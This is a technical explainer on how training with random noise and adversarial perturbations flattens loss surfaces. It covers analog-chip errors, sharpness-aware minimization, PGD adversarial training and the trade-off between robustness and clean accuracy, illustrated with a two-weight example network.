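# Smoothing the loss surface with noise and adversarial training: the robustness it gives and what it costs

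## Loss surfaces and the disturbances a network meets

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as the label "cat". Engineers normally train it with exact weights and unaltered inputs. In use, however, some chips store the weights only approximately, and people who want a wrong answer can tamper with the input. Many researchers therefore disturb the network during training, either at random or in the most damaging direction a search can find, so that it tolerates disturbances later. The usual explanation for why this helps is that it flattens the loss surface, which describes how the network's error changes when its weights or inputs change.

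### One network, two surfaces

Training requires a measure of how wrong a network's output is, called the loss. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly computing how steeply it rises or falls with each weight and moving every weight a small step downhill.

A network with two weights, a and b, is enough to show the geometry of a loss surface. It multiplies its input x by a and then by b, so its output is abx. Let the input and the correct output both be 1, and let the loss be the squared error, (abx − 1)². With both weights at 0.5, the output is 0.25 and the loss is 0.56. The slope of the loss with respect to each weight is −0.75, so a downhill step of 0.2 times the slope raises both weights to 0.65 and cuts the loss to 0.33. Further steps move both weights towards 1 and the loss towards zero.

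Gradient descent can instead end at a = 10 and b = 0.1 if it starts from another point and takes smaller steps. The product is still 1, so the loss is still zero and the network maps each input to the same output as in the balanced setting (1 and 1). The two settings behave differently only when something moves the weights. Adding 0.1 to b raises the output from 1 to 1.1 in the balanced setting, for a loss of 0.01, but to 2 in the lopsided setting (10 and 0.1), for a loss of 1. The loss surface is flat around the balanced setting and sharp around the lopsided one.

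Curvature measures this. The second derivatives of the loss form a matrix, the Hessian H, whose eigenvalues measure how strongly the surface bends in each direction. At the bottom of a valley, where the slope is zero, a small shift v in the weights raises the loss by about ½vᵀHv. In the example, the larger eigenvalue is 2(a² + b²), which is 4 for the balanced setting and 200 for the lopsided one. The other eigenvalue is zero in both, because raising one weight and lowering the other so that their product stays at 1 leaves the loss unchanged. *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (2021) also uses the Hessian's eigenvalues to measure sharpness, after rescaling the weights to a common size.

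Everything so far concerns the weight surface, which is the loss as the weights vary and the input stays fixed. The input surface is the loss as the input x varies and the weights stay fixed. In the example, it is (x − 1)² at both settings, with a second derivative of 2, so an input error of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.01 at either setting. Moving from the lopsided to the balanced setting flattens the weight surface fiftyfold but does not change the input surface.

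Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, distinguish, for real networks, the loss surface over the weights from the one over the inputs. Writers cause much confusion when they refer to "the" loss landscape without saying which one they mean. One surface can even become sharper as the other becomes flatter. For logistic regression, a single-layer classifier, *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* gives a theoretical argument that training on attacked examples, which flattens the loss over the inputs, sharpens the loss over the weights.

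Whether a surface counts as flat depends on how large the disturbances are relative to the weights. Wu and colleagues point out that in networks with a common type of unit (the ReLU), multiplying a layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the function unchanged. The lopsided and balanced settings in the example are related in this way. An error of 0.1 is a tenth of b in the balanced setting and all of it in the lopsided one. If the error is instead 10 percent of the weight, the loss rises by 0.01 at both settings.

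### Why chip errors are mostly random

Analog in-memory computing carries out a network's multiplications inside the memory that holds its weights. As Karfakis and Gupta (2026) describe in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, each memory cell holds a weight as an electrical conductance, a voltage on the cell's row represents the input, and the current through the cell is proportional to their product. The currents in a column add up on a shared wire, and a converter turns the sum back into a digital number. This can save energy because moving weights between memory and processor can use more energy than the arithmetic. Karfakis and Gupta cite system studies that project 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre processor, for models that fit on such hardware.

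The answers are only approximately right, and the errors can greatly reduce the accuracy of a network unprepared for them. Karfakis and Gupta simulated one memory technology with coarse, 6-bit converters. One day after programming, accuracy was down from 84.5 to 37.4 percent for the image classifier ViT-B/16 and from 74.4 to 27.0 percent for the language model Phi-4.

Much of the inexactness has physical causes. Rasch, Mackin and colleagues (2023), in *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*, list thermal noise, randomness in how the memory material switches, and differences between devices that arise during manufacture. Write errors occur when the chip programs a weight and then persist, while read noise changes with every multiplication. A common model of write error, which Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) use in *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital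 Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees*, adds a random value to each weight, drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. With constants that earlier researchers fitted to a 64-core chip, the standard deviation is about 1.4 percent of the column's largest weight when the intended weight is zero, and about 12 percent when the intended weight is the largest in the column. This error varies from device to device and cannot be controlled after fabrication.

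Hardware errors are mostly, but not entirely, random. To model the research chip BrainScaleS-2, Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, needs fixed deviations for each multiplier and a saturation curve for each column, as well as random electrical noise. Rounding and clipping in the converters are not random either. But none of these errors is chosen to increase the loss. Someone who trains one network for many chips, as Rasch and colleagues do, also cannot know which fixed deviations a given chip will have, so for training these are effectively random too.

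### Why attacks are worst-case

An attacker chooses the disturbance after seeing the network. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, formalize this with a set of allowed changes to each input, small enough that a person would still see the same picture. The attacker picks the change in this set that raises the loss most. Researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the network completely. The attacker can then compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, much as a training program computes it with respect to the weights, and use it to find which way to change each pixel to raise the loss.

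In a space of d dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient, so only about 1/√d of its length points uphill. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove that random noise must be about √d times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change a classifier's answer, provided the boundary between the classes does not bend too much. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so the factor is about 55. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives an example of a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs that is at least 15 times more robust to random noise than to adversarial noise.

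A network can therefore withstand visible random noise and still fail on an invisible change. Fawzi and colleagues show that, for linear classifiers, even an attacker confined to a random subspace with 1 percent of the dimensions needs a perturbation only about 10 times the worst-case size, which may still go unnoticed in a complex image.

### Four ways to disturb training

Crossing the kind of disturbance with the place where it enters gives four training methods.

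| | Weights disturbed | Inputs disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| **Random** | Hardware-aware noise injection | Gaussian noise on inputs |
| **Worst-case** | Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) | Adversarial training |

Random methods minimize the average loss over many draws of the noise. Worst-case methods minimize the highest loss that any disturbance up to a fixed size can cause, so training combines an inner search for disturbances that raise the loss with an outer search for weights that lower it.

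Hardware-aware noise injection simulates the chip's errors in the forward pass during training. Rasch and colleagues retrain a conventionally trained network with simulated write, read and conversion errors. Gaussian noise on inputs has the longest history of general use. Klein traces it from early work comparing it with other ways to improve accuracy on new data to later attempts to use it as a defence against attacks.

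Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) moves the weights a short way in a direction that raises the loss, then computes the gradient there. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, designed it to improve accuracy on new data, not to withstand hardware errors or attacks. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, it cut one network's test error from 2.2 to 1.6 percent. Mądry and colleagues' form of adversarial training replaces each training input with an attacked version, found by changing the input in repeated small steps that raise the loss.

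Robustness in one column of the table may partly carry over to another. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) considers a layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. If the input is disturbed by δ, the layer produces Wx + Wδ; if the weights are disturbed by δ, it produces Wx + δx. In both cases the next layer receives the correct value plus an error, so a network that tolerates one error might tolerate the other. This is an intuition, and the paper's theory covers only a simple linear classifier. The two errors also differ, since Wδ depends on the weights and δx on the input.

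Disturbances can also affect the activations, the values that one layer passes to the next. On an analog chip this is unavoidable, because every layer's output goes through noisy circuits and a converter. Klein injects noise into the activations because it captures what has accumulated from both the weights and the computation. Noise may also reduce accuracy most at this point. When Rasch and colleagues raised one chip error at a time until each produced the same average error in the multiplication, those acting on a layer's inputs or outputs lowered accuracy more than those acting on its weights. In worst-case versions, an attacker perturbs the network's internal representation. The methods can also be combined, and Wu and colleagues perturb inputs and weights adversarially in the same training run.

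### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the budget

Clean accuracy is the share of undisturbed test inputs that the network answers correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it answers correctly under every change the attacker may make, so it is meaningful only when those changes are stated. Researchers usually specify them with a perturbation budget, ε, which caps the size of the change in a chosen norm, or measure of length.

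*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended image classifiers, sets the budgets that most of the field uses. In the maximum norm (ℓ∞), which measures only the largest change to any single number, the budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Colour values normally run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may shift each value by up to 8 levels in CIFAR-10 and 4 in ImageNet. In the Euclidean norm (ℓ2), the square root of the summed squares of the changes, the budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Changing every number in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change with a Euclidean length of about 1.7, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

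Computing exact robust accuracy is infeasible for networks of useful size, so researchers attack the network and count the inputs it still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack could cause more errors. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks, to make the bound reasonably tight. For random disturbances, the natural measure is an average. Rasch and colleagues program the same network onto a simulated chip about two dozen times and report the mean error, and RobustBench averages its results over types and severities of natural image corruption.

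In a small example from Zhang and colleagues, the training method with the highest robust accuracy has the lowest clean accuracy. Ordinary training gives 76.0 percent clean accuracy and 3.4 percent robust accuracy against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 32/255. SAM raises both figures, to 78.7 and 25.4 percent. Adversarial training in the ℓ2 norm reaches 57.5 percent robust accuracy but only 64.2 percent clean. The SAM result is striking because SAM doesn't train on attacked images, but the budget is a quarter of the usual one, and about three in four images are still misclassified under attack.

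### Four claims

The case for disturbed training is a chain, and each link is open to test:

1. Training under disturbance flattens the loss surface.
2. A flat loss surface makes the network robust.
3. The robustness holds for the disturbances that the network meets in use.
4. The price in clean accuracy and in computation is acceptable.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured the flatness of the loss surface over a network's weights under random and worst-case shifts. They found that flatter networks kept more of their robustness on new images. Wu and colleagues found the same tendency, but the method with the flattest surface in their comparison was not the most robust, because it stopped training early and had learned less robustness to keep. In that comparison, flatness determined how well robustness carried over to new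 images but was a poor guide to how much robustness the training had produced.

On the third claim, Klein reports that in a comparative study, training with noise protected against analog noise better than the other methods did, but only when the noise in training resembled the noise in use. A change in temperature can make the two differ.

The fourth depends on the alternatives. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended classifiers with undefended ones. The most robust on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget has 93.6 percent clean accuracy and 75.28 percent robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best undefended model. For analog chips, the alternatives are newer. Karfakis and Gupta rearrange the weights and inputs mathematically before they reach the array, which restores the ViT-B/16 classifier's accuracy from 37.4 to 82.9 percent without any training.

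## How random noise smooths the loss

The first of the four claims is that training with disturbances flattens the loss surface. For random noise, short calculations largely settle this question and show that the effect depends on where the noise is added and whether it grows with the weights.

### One training step

Noise injection changes each step of gradient descent only slightly. The training program

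1. draws a random number for every weight, usually from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ;
2. adds these numbers to the weights and runs the forward pass;
3. computes the slope of the resulting loss with respect to each weight;
4. uses these slopes to update the clean weights, and discards the noise.

The two-weight network from before, with output abx, has zero loss in its lopsided setting (a = 10, b = 0.1), so ordinary training would stop there. If noise with σ = 0.1 happens to add 0.05 to a and 0.1 to b, the weights become 10.05 and 0.2, the output is 2.01 instead of 1, and the loss is 1.02. The slope is 0.4 for a and 20.3 for b, so the update lowers b sharply. Another draw may raise it just as sharply. Over many draws, these changes to b nearly cancel, leaving an average slope of 0.2 for a and 0.002 for b. The larger weight, a, slowly shrinks, b rises to compensate,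 and the network drifts towards the balanced setting.

Training needs only one draw of the noise per step. Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2022) note in *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection* that the slope from a single draw is correct on average, so ordinary stochastic gradient descent can use it. Some programs only approximate the slope. For example, Zhou, Kadambi and colleagues (2020), in *Noisy Machines*, train networks for analog chips with noisy weights in the forward pass but clean weights in the backward pass.

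### The average loss is a blurred loss

Training with noise therefore lowers the average loss around the current weights w, not the loss L(w) itself:

L_σ(w) = average of L(w + σz),

where z is a list of independent draws from the standard normal distribution. This is a Gaussian blur. Each point on the new surface is a weighted average of the old surface around it, much as photo software blurs a picture by mixing each pixel with its neighbours.

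Blurring limits how sharply a surface can bend. Suppose L is G-Lipschitz, meaning its slope never exceeds G. In *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization*, Duchi, Bartlett and Wainwright (2012) prove that the gradient of L_σ is then Lipschitz with constant G/σ, so it changes by at most Gr/σ between two points a distance r apart. For example, the slope of |x| jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, so its curvature there is infinite. After a blur with σ = 0.1, the curvature at zero is about 8, below the limit of G/σ = 10.

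Duchi and colleagues assume a convex function, one with a single valley, but the limit on how fast the gradient can change also holds for the loss of a neural network, which is not convex. The slope of the smoothed loss at a point is a weighted average of the original slopes around it, and a small move changes the weights only a little.

More noise makes the loss surface smoother but can move it further from the original. The blurred loss can differ from the original by up to Gσ√d, where d is the number of weights, and Duchi and colleagues show that for some functions no choice of σ avoids this trade-off. For a network with a million weights, √d is 1,000, so the bound is a very weak guarantee that the two losses are close.

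The blurred surface is smooth whatever the weights are, but a network run without noise still has the original loss, which may not be flat. Noise injection gives such a network a flatter surface around its weights only if it leads training to a region where the original surface is already flat. If the network will instead run on a noisy chip, and the noise in training matches the noise in use, L_σ is exactly the average loss to expect on the chip.

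### A penalty on curvature

A second-order expansion shows which weights the blurred loss favours. For small σ,

L(w + σz) ≈ L(w) + σgᵀz + ½σ²zᵀHz,

where g is the gradient and H the Hessian. The draws average to zero, so the gradient term disappears. In zᵀHz, products of two different draws also average to zero, while each squared draw averages to one. This leaves the sum of the diagonal entries of H, its trace:

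L_σ(w) ≈ L(w) + (σ²/2) tr(H).

The trace is also the sum of the eigenvalues, so noise adds a penalty on the total curvature over all directions.

Averaging the loss over noise can change which of two minima is lower. Suppose a sharp minimum has a loss of 0.10 and a curvature of 100, and a wide one has a loss of 0.30 and a curvature of 4. With σ = 0.1, the noise adds σ²/2 = 0.005 times the curvature to each loss. The sharp minimum then averages 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.60 and the wide one 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.32, so training with noise favours the wide one although its ordinary loss is three times as high. Below σ ≈ 0.065, the sharp minimum still has the lower average.

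For the two-weight network, the average loss is exactly (ab − 1)² + σ²(a² + b²) + σ⁴, where the middle term is the trace penalty. With σ = 0.1, the average loss is 0.02 in the balanced setting and 1.00 in the lopsided one, though both have zero loss without noise. The lowest average is in the flat part of the valley, at a = b = 0.995, where the output is 0.99 instead of 1, so the network makes a small error on clean inputs.

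In larger networks the trace has two parts. The first measures how strongly the outputs respond to each weight, and is never negative for the usual losses. The second multiplies the remaining error by the curvature of the outputs, and can be positive or negative. Orvieto and colleagues prove that the second part becomes negligible as σ shrinks, provided the network can fit its data perfectly and smoothness conditions hold. With squared error, the first part penalises the squared slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. In a two-layer linear network, this penalty favours low-rank matrices, which are simpler maps from input to output.

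### When the approximation fails

The expansion assumes that the curvature is roughly constant over the distance the noise covers. In the comparison of two minima, suppose the surface around the sharp one stops rising at a loss of 0.5. The formula still gives an average loss of 0.60, which is impossible because no point nearby exceeds 0.5. The true average is 0.324, close to the average for the wide minimum.

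Kinks cause the opposite error. The function |x| has zero second derivative at x = 0.05, so the formula predicts no effect from noise, but noise with σ = 0.1 raises the average from 0.05 to 0.09. Networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged, have many kinks.

The last term of the average loss also grows with the number of weights. If the two-weight network is widened to d hidden units side by side, the term grows from σ⁴ to dσ⁴. With σ = 0.1, the trace penalty at the best weights stays near 0.02 at any width, but the last term passes it at 200 units and reaches 1 at 10,000. In this linear network the term is the same for all weights, so it does not move the minimum. However, it reflects how much the output varies between noise draws, and that variation makes individual training steps erratic.

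Orvieto and colleagues observed this in linear networks. Adding noise to all weights at once lowered the penalized loss with 50 hidden units, as the theory predicts, but not with 300. They propose adding noise to one randomly chosen layer per step and multiplying σ by the square root of the number of layers, which leaves the trace penalty unchanged and removes the σ⁴ term. On CIFAR-10, this layer-by-layer noise raised the test accuracy of a ResNet-18, a common image classifier with about 11 million weights, by 0.3 points over a baseline of about 94.4 percent. Noise in all layers helped only when it was very small. At σ = 0.1 it greatly increased the trace of the Hessian, so too much noise can sharpen the surface it is meant to smooth.

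Wider networks can be less fragile when the noise scales with their weights. Zhou and colleagues took small image classifiers that had trained without noise and added noise in fixed proportion to the spread of each layer's weights. A wider version lost less accuracy than the original, and a deeper one lost more. Orvieto and colleagues instead fixed the noise's absolute size. Individual weights typically become smaller as a layer widens, so the same σ disturbs each weight relatively more. If the noise shrinks with the weights, the σ⁴ term falls with width instead of growing.

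### Noise on the inputs

An older paper, Bishop's *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995), gives the corresponding result for inputs. The network has output y(x) and target t, and is trained with squared error on inputs with added random noise. Expanding the error as above gives two extra terms. One contains the squared slopes of y with respect to the inputs, and the other contains the second derivatives of y multiplied by the error y − t.

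The second term drops out near the best solution. With plenty of data and a flexible enough network, the output at the minimum is the average target for each input, up to a correction of order σ². The errors y − t then average to nearly zero, even if individual ones are large. Training with noise therefore has the same solution as training without noise on

squared error + σ² × the average sum of squared slopes ∂y/∂x.

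This penalty on squared derivatives is a Tikhonov regularizer, a standard way to make a fitted function smooth. Training with noise is equivalent to adding the penalty only if the noise is small, has mean zero, and is uncorrelated and equally strong across inputs. The data set must also be large, and the network must be able to represent the average targets. The equivalence holds for the end result of training, not for each step. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, Bishop obtains a similar penalty that weights each squared slope by 1/(y(1 − y)), where y is the network's output. This penalty does not have the standard Tikhonov form, and its weight is largest where the output is close to 0 or 1.

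In *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, Reed, Marks and Oh (1992) describe the effective target under input noise as the true target blurred by the noise distribution, which loses fine detail in the true function. They also note that training needs many more presentations of the examples to average out the noise.

Input noise that smooths the loss over the inputs does not necessarily flatten it over the weights. In the two-weight network, it adds σ²(ab)² to the average loss, and this term is the same in the balanced and lopsided settings because both have the same product ab.

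In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, Yoo and Yoon (2025) nevertheless show that a change to the inputs can reproduce the effect of a small change to the weights. The input change may need to be larger than the weight change, but at most by a factor that depends on how strongly the output responds to each. If training keeps the loss low throughout a neighbourhood of each input, the loss is therefore also low in some neighbourhood of the weights. In the two-weight network, the factor is 1.4 for the balanced setting and 10 for the lopsided one, so the same tolerance to input changes guarantees about a seventh as much tolerance to weight changes in the lopsided setting.

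### Noise on the weights, and the way around it

Murray and Edwards (1992), in *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalisation and Learning Trajectory*, made an early case for weight noise, with analog chips in mind. They multiplied each weight by a random factor, so larger weights received more noise. The resulting penalty multiplies the squared slope of the output with respect to each weight by the square of that weight. It is smallest when the output depends a little on many weights rather than heavily on a few.

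Murray and Edwards tested this on two small tasks, telling eyes from other parts of a face and recognizing letters, with 35 trained networks for each noise level. Networks trained with noise kept more of their accuracy when the experimenters deleted weights at random. In the eye task, accuracy on new images rose from 67.9 percent without noise to 75.4 percent with 40 percent noise. They concede that their expansion is not quantitatively valid at that noise level, so the experiments support only the theory's qualitative predictions. The networks were also tiny by present standards.

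Additive noise has a fixed size, so it disturbs a layer's output relatively less as the weights grow. If every weight in the layer grows tenfold, the output does too, and the noise becomes a tenth as large relative to it. Proportional noise avoids this problem. Zhou and colleagues found that with additive noise and no limit on the weights, increasing the weights soon became the most effective way to lower the loss during training.

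The two-weight network can't reduce the effect of the noise by growing all its weights, because the output must equal 1 and a larger a requires a smaller b. Many classifiers can, because the predicted class depends only on which output is largest, so all the outputs can grow together. Many networks also contain batch normalization, which rescales each layer's output to a standard spread, so the weights before it can grow without changing what the network computes. This growth makes the loss surface flatter in absolute terms, but the network tolerates no larger error as a fraction of its weights. It therefore doesn't help on an analog chip, where the largest weight has to be scaled to the highest conductance the device can store, whatever its numerical value.

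A network can't reduce the relative effect of proportional noise by scaling up its weights, since multiplying the weights by ten multiplies the noise by ten. Proportional noise penalizes reliance on large weights that cancel. For example, when two weights must add up to 1 and each carries 10 percent noise, the noise adds 0.005 to the average squared error for weights of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.01 for 1 and 0, and 1.81 for 10 and −9.

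Zhou and colleagues describe two remedies. The program can recompute the noise level from the range of the weights after every update, or it can clip the weights to a fixed range and keep the noise constant. They found clipping more stable and more accurate. In their main experiments, they clipped each layer's weights at two standard deviations.

### Noise on the activations

Noise can also enter between layers. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, derive the penalty for adding noise to the input and to every layer's activations except the final output. With squared error, each of these layers adds a term to the penalty equal to σ² times the squared slopes of the output with respect to that layer's activations. The input layer's term is Bishop's penalty.

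Noise from every earlier layer passes through the later layers, so the slopes of later layers enter this sum more often and the penalty is strongest near the output. The penalty also discourages rapid oscillation, which requires steep slopes. When Camuto and colleagues trained networks to fit sums of sine waves, the networks trained with noise learned smoother functions with weaker high frequencies. Replacing the noise with the calculated penalty gave nearly the same test loss and trace of the weight Hessian throughout training, which is good evidence that the penalty explains most of the effect.

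Camuto and colleagues also argue that activation noise makes wide minima in the weights more likely. The two-weight network shows that this is not guaranteed. Noise added between the two weights is multiplied by b before it reaches the output, so it adds σ²b² to the average loss. This term favours a small b and a large a, the lopsided setting where the weight surface is sharpest.

| Noise of size 0.1 | Added loss, balanced (1 and 1) | Added loss, lopsided (10 and 0.1) |
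|---|---|---|
| Added to both weights | 0.0201 | 1.0002 |
| Proportional to each weight | 0.0201 | 0.0201 |
| Added to the input | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Added between the weights | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Larger networks show the same tendency towards large weights. In *Walking Noise*, Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022) inject noise after each layer in turn. For each position, they fit a curve to the accuracy and record the midpoint noise level, at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its best value to chance. In more than 490,000 runs on small image and speech classifiers, training with noise greatly raised this level.

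With additive noise, much of the tolerance came from growth in the weights. In LeNet-5, a small image classifier, the average weights in a layer were 13 to 51 times as large without a cap as with one when the network used batch normalization, but only 0.6 to 1.7 times as large when it didn't. Klein later wrote in a dissertation that batch normalization suppresses weight growth, but the measured weights contradict this. It is less clear whether batch normalization helps overall. With additive noise in all layers at once, it raised the midpoint level of LeNet-5 on all four image data sets but lowered that of a fully connected network on all five data sets.

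This growth in activations makes some large gains hard to interpret. Klein reports that noisy training raised the midpoint level from 0.29 to 2.59 in LeNet-5 and from 0.49 to 3.02 in ResNet-18. The noise had a fixed size, so larger activations may account for part of the improvement.

When noise multiplies the activations, larger weights no longer reduce its effect, but Borras and colleagues found that networks can become robust to it in another way. With batch normalization, some layers could receive noise with a standard deviation of 10¹⁰ while accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by at most 10 points. Their activations had split into two groups, one near zero and one very large. Zero times any factor is still zero, so later layers could distinguish the groups even though the noise had scrambled the exact values. When the researchers replaced every value in a group with a single number, accuracy hardly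 changed. Murray and Edwards had predicted something similar for weight noise, whose penalty favours hidden units that are firmly on or off.

This protection fails for noise in the last layers, where too little of the network remains to decode the two groups, so it cannot save a network with strong noise everywhere. When both kinds of noise are strong, the protection also depends on their order. The two groups survived additive noise up to about ten times as strong as the multiplicative noise, but only if the multiplicative noise was applied first.

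## How worst-case perturbations smooth the loss

Adversarial training minimizes the highest loss, rather than the average, in a neighbourhood of the inputs, and SAM does the same for the weights. The highest loss depends strongly on the slope, which averaging cancels out, and more on the sharpest direction than on all the others. Taking the maximum also makes training harder, because it can put kinks in a smooth surface.

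### A minimum over a maximum

Mądry and colleagues write adversarial training as one problem inside another:

minimize over w the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(w, x + δ, y) ],

where w stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and S for the set of allowed changes. If training brings the whole expression close to zero, no allowed change raises the loss much.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For each image, the training program

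1. adds a random change within the budget;
2. computes the slope of the loss with respect to every pixel value;
3. moves each value up or down by a fixed step, whichever raises the loss;
4. returns any value that has left the budget to the nearest edge;
5. repeats steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

The program then updates the weights using the slopes of the loss at the attacked image, as it would for an ordinary training image. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 levels each and kept every pixel value within 8 levels of the original. A pixel value of 100 could therefore range from 92 to 108. If the attack starts that pixel at 105 and higher values raise the loss, two steps take it to 109, and the program sets it back to 108.

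PGD could stop at a poor local maximum and miss a much more damaging change. To check this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on individual test images, using 100,000 random starting points for each. The runs ended far apart, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. This does not rule out a rare, much worse change that gradients fail to find.

The worst perturbation depends on the weights, so updating the weights with the gradient at the current worst input also needs a justification. Danskin's theorem shows that this gradient gives a downhill direction for the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for ReLU networks and PGD, but in practice the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

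### Why the slope matters

For a small change δ, the loss is about L(x) + g·δ, where g lists the slopes of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Random noise averages the slope term away, but an attacker with a budget in the maximum norm moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, so the terms all add up:

highest loss ≈ L(x) + ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|).

The sum in brackets is the 1-norm of the gradient, so adversarial training penalizes, to first order, the slope of the input surface. The fast gradient sign method is a one-step attack that changes each input coordinate by ε in the direction that increases the loss. It reaches this maximum if the surface is linear.

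A linear classifier shows how large the effect is. Suppose it multiplies 3,072 pixel values, scaled from 0 to 1, by weights of +0.05 or −0.05 and adds the results. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, can shift the output by 3,072 × 0.05 × 0.031, or about 4.8. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of them cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.09. A correctly classified image with an output of 2 has a logistic loss of 0.13. The attack lowers the output to −2.8 and raises the loss to 2.88, while the random change typically leaves the loss between 0.12 and 0.14.

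For two-class linear classifiers, the first-order form is exact in the output. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) show in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* that the attack subtracts ε times the 1-norm of the weights from every example's margin, the amount by which the output favours the correct class. If pixel i favours the correct class by mᵢ on average, a weight wᵢ of the right sign adds |wᵢ|mᵢ to the average margin, and the attacker takes away ε|wᵢ|. On its own, a pixel with mᵢ below ε therefore lowers the average margin under attack. If every pixel is that weak, the best choice is to set all weights to zero. Liu and colleagues also prove that, for linear classifiers with more classes, the best classifier ignores its input when ε is large enough.

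### Sharpness-aware minimization

SAM solves the same kind of problem, but perturbs the weights instead of the inputs. It minimizes the highest value of L(w + v) over all weight shifts v whose Euclidean length is at most ρ. Aizawa and Hayashi (2025) describe the steps in *Flatness-aware Curriculum Learning via Adversarial Difficulty*. SAM computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to the weights and moves the weights uphill by ρg/‖g‖, a single step of length ρ, whereas PGD takes several steps. It computes a second gradient there, returns to the original weights and uses the second gradient to update them.

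The two-weight network with output abx shows why this leads to flatter regions. Suppose training hovers around the lopsided setting (a = 10, b = 0.1), with b at 0.11 in one step and 0.09 in another. The ordinary slopes for a are 0.022 and −0.018, which nearly cancel. With ρ = 0.1, SAM moves b up to 0.21 in the first case and down to −0.01 in the second. The slopes for a are then 0.46 and 0.02, both positive, so a shrinks either way. The slopes for b are about 22 and −22, which cancel. The network therefore drifts towards the balanced setting, as it does with random weight noise.

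Like additive noise, SAM's shift has a fixed size however large the weights are. Adaptive versions allow larger shifts for larger weights. *SAMSON* (Mordido, Henwood and colleagues, 2022) also takes each layer's largest weight into account, and uses the method to counter chip errors.

On CIFAR-100, Aizawa and Hayashi found that SAM raised the accuracy of three networks by one to two points. Late in SAM training, the loss and its slope with respect to the input became small for nearly all images, but the relative rise in loss under a one-step attack still separated fragile images from robust ones. A small slope at the image is therefore weak evidence that the loss surface stays flat across the whole perturbation budget.

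### Average and largest curvature

At a minimum of the loss the slope is zero, so the curvature determines how much more an attacker's shift raises the loss than random noise does. A shift of length r in a random direction raises the loss on average by ½r² times the mean of the Hessian's eigenvalues, while the worst shift of the same length raises it by ½r² times the largest eigenvalue.

Consider three valleys over 1,000 weights, and shifts of length 0.1:

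| Curvature | Average rise, random shift | Rise, worst shift |
|---|---|---|
| 100 in one direction, 0 in the rest | 0.0005 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 in every direction | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 100 in every direction | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first valley, the worst shift does 1,000 times as much damage as a random one. Training with noise does not favor the second valley over the first, although an attacker could exploit the first far more easily. Random errors do 1,000 times as much damage in the third valley as in the first, but worst-case training does not favor the first over the third.

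The comparison depends on keeping the length of the shift fixed. Noise with σ = 0.1 on each of 1,000 weights has a length of about 3.2, not 0.1, and raises the average loss in the first valley by 0.5. Strong enough noise can penalize a single sharp direction as heavily as an attacker does, but it also shifts the weights just as much in every other direction.

### The input surface after adversarial training

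Adversarial training flattens the loss surface of real networks with respect to the input. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) took a conventionally trained ResNet-18 and trained it for 20 more epochs, or passes through the data, on attacked CIFAR-10 images. They estimated all 3,072 eigenvalues of the input Hessian at 100 test images, before and after. Because a ReLU network's outputs are piecewise linear in the input, they compared gradients a finite distance apart instead of using exact second derivatives. A few eigenvalues were very large before the extra training, and the curvature was much lower afterwards. They found the same on photographs of house numbers.

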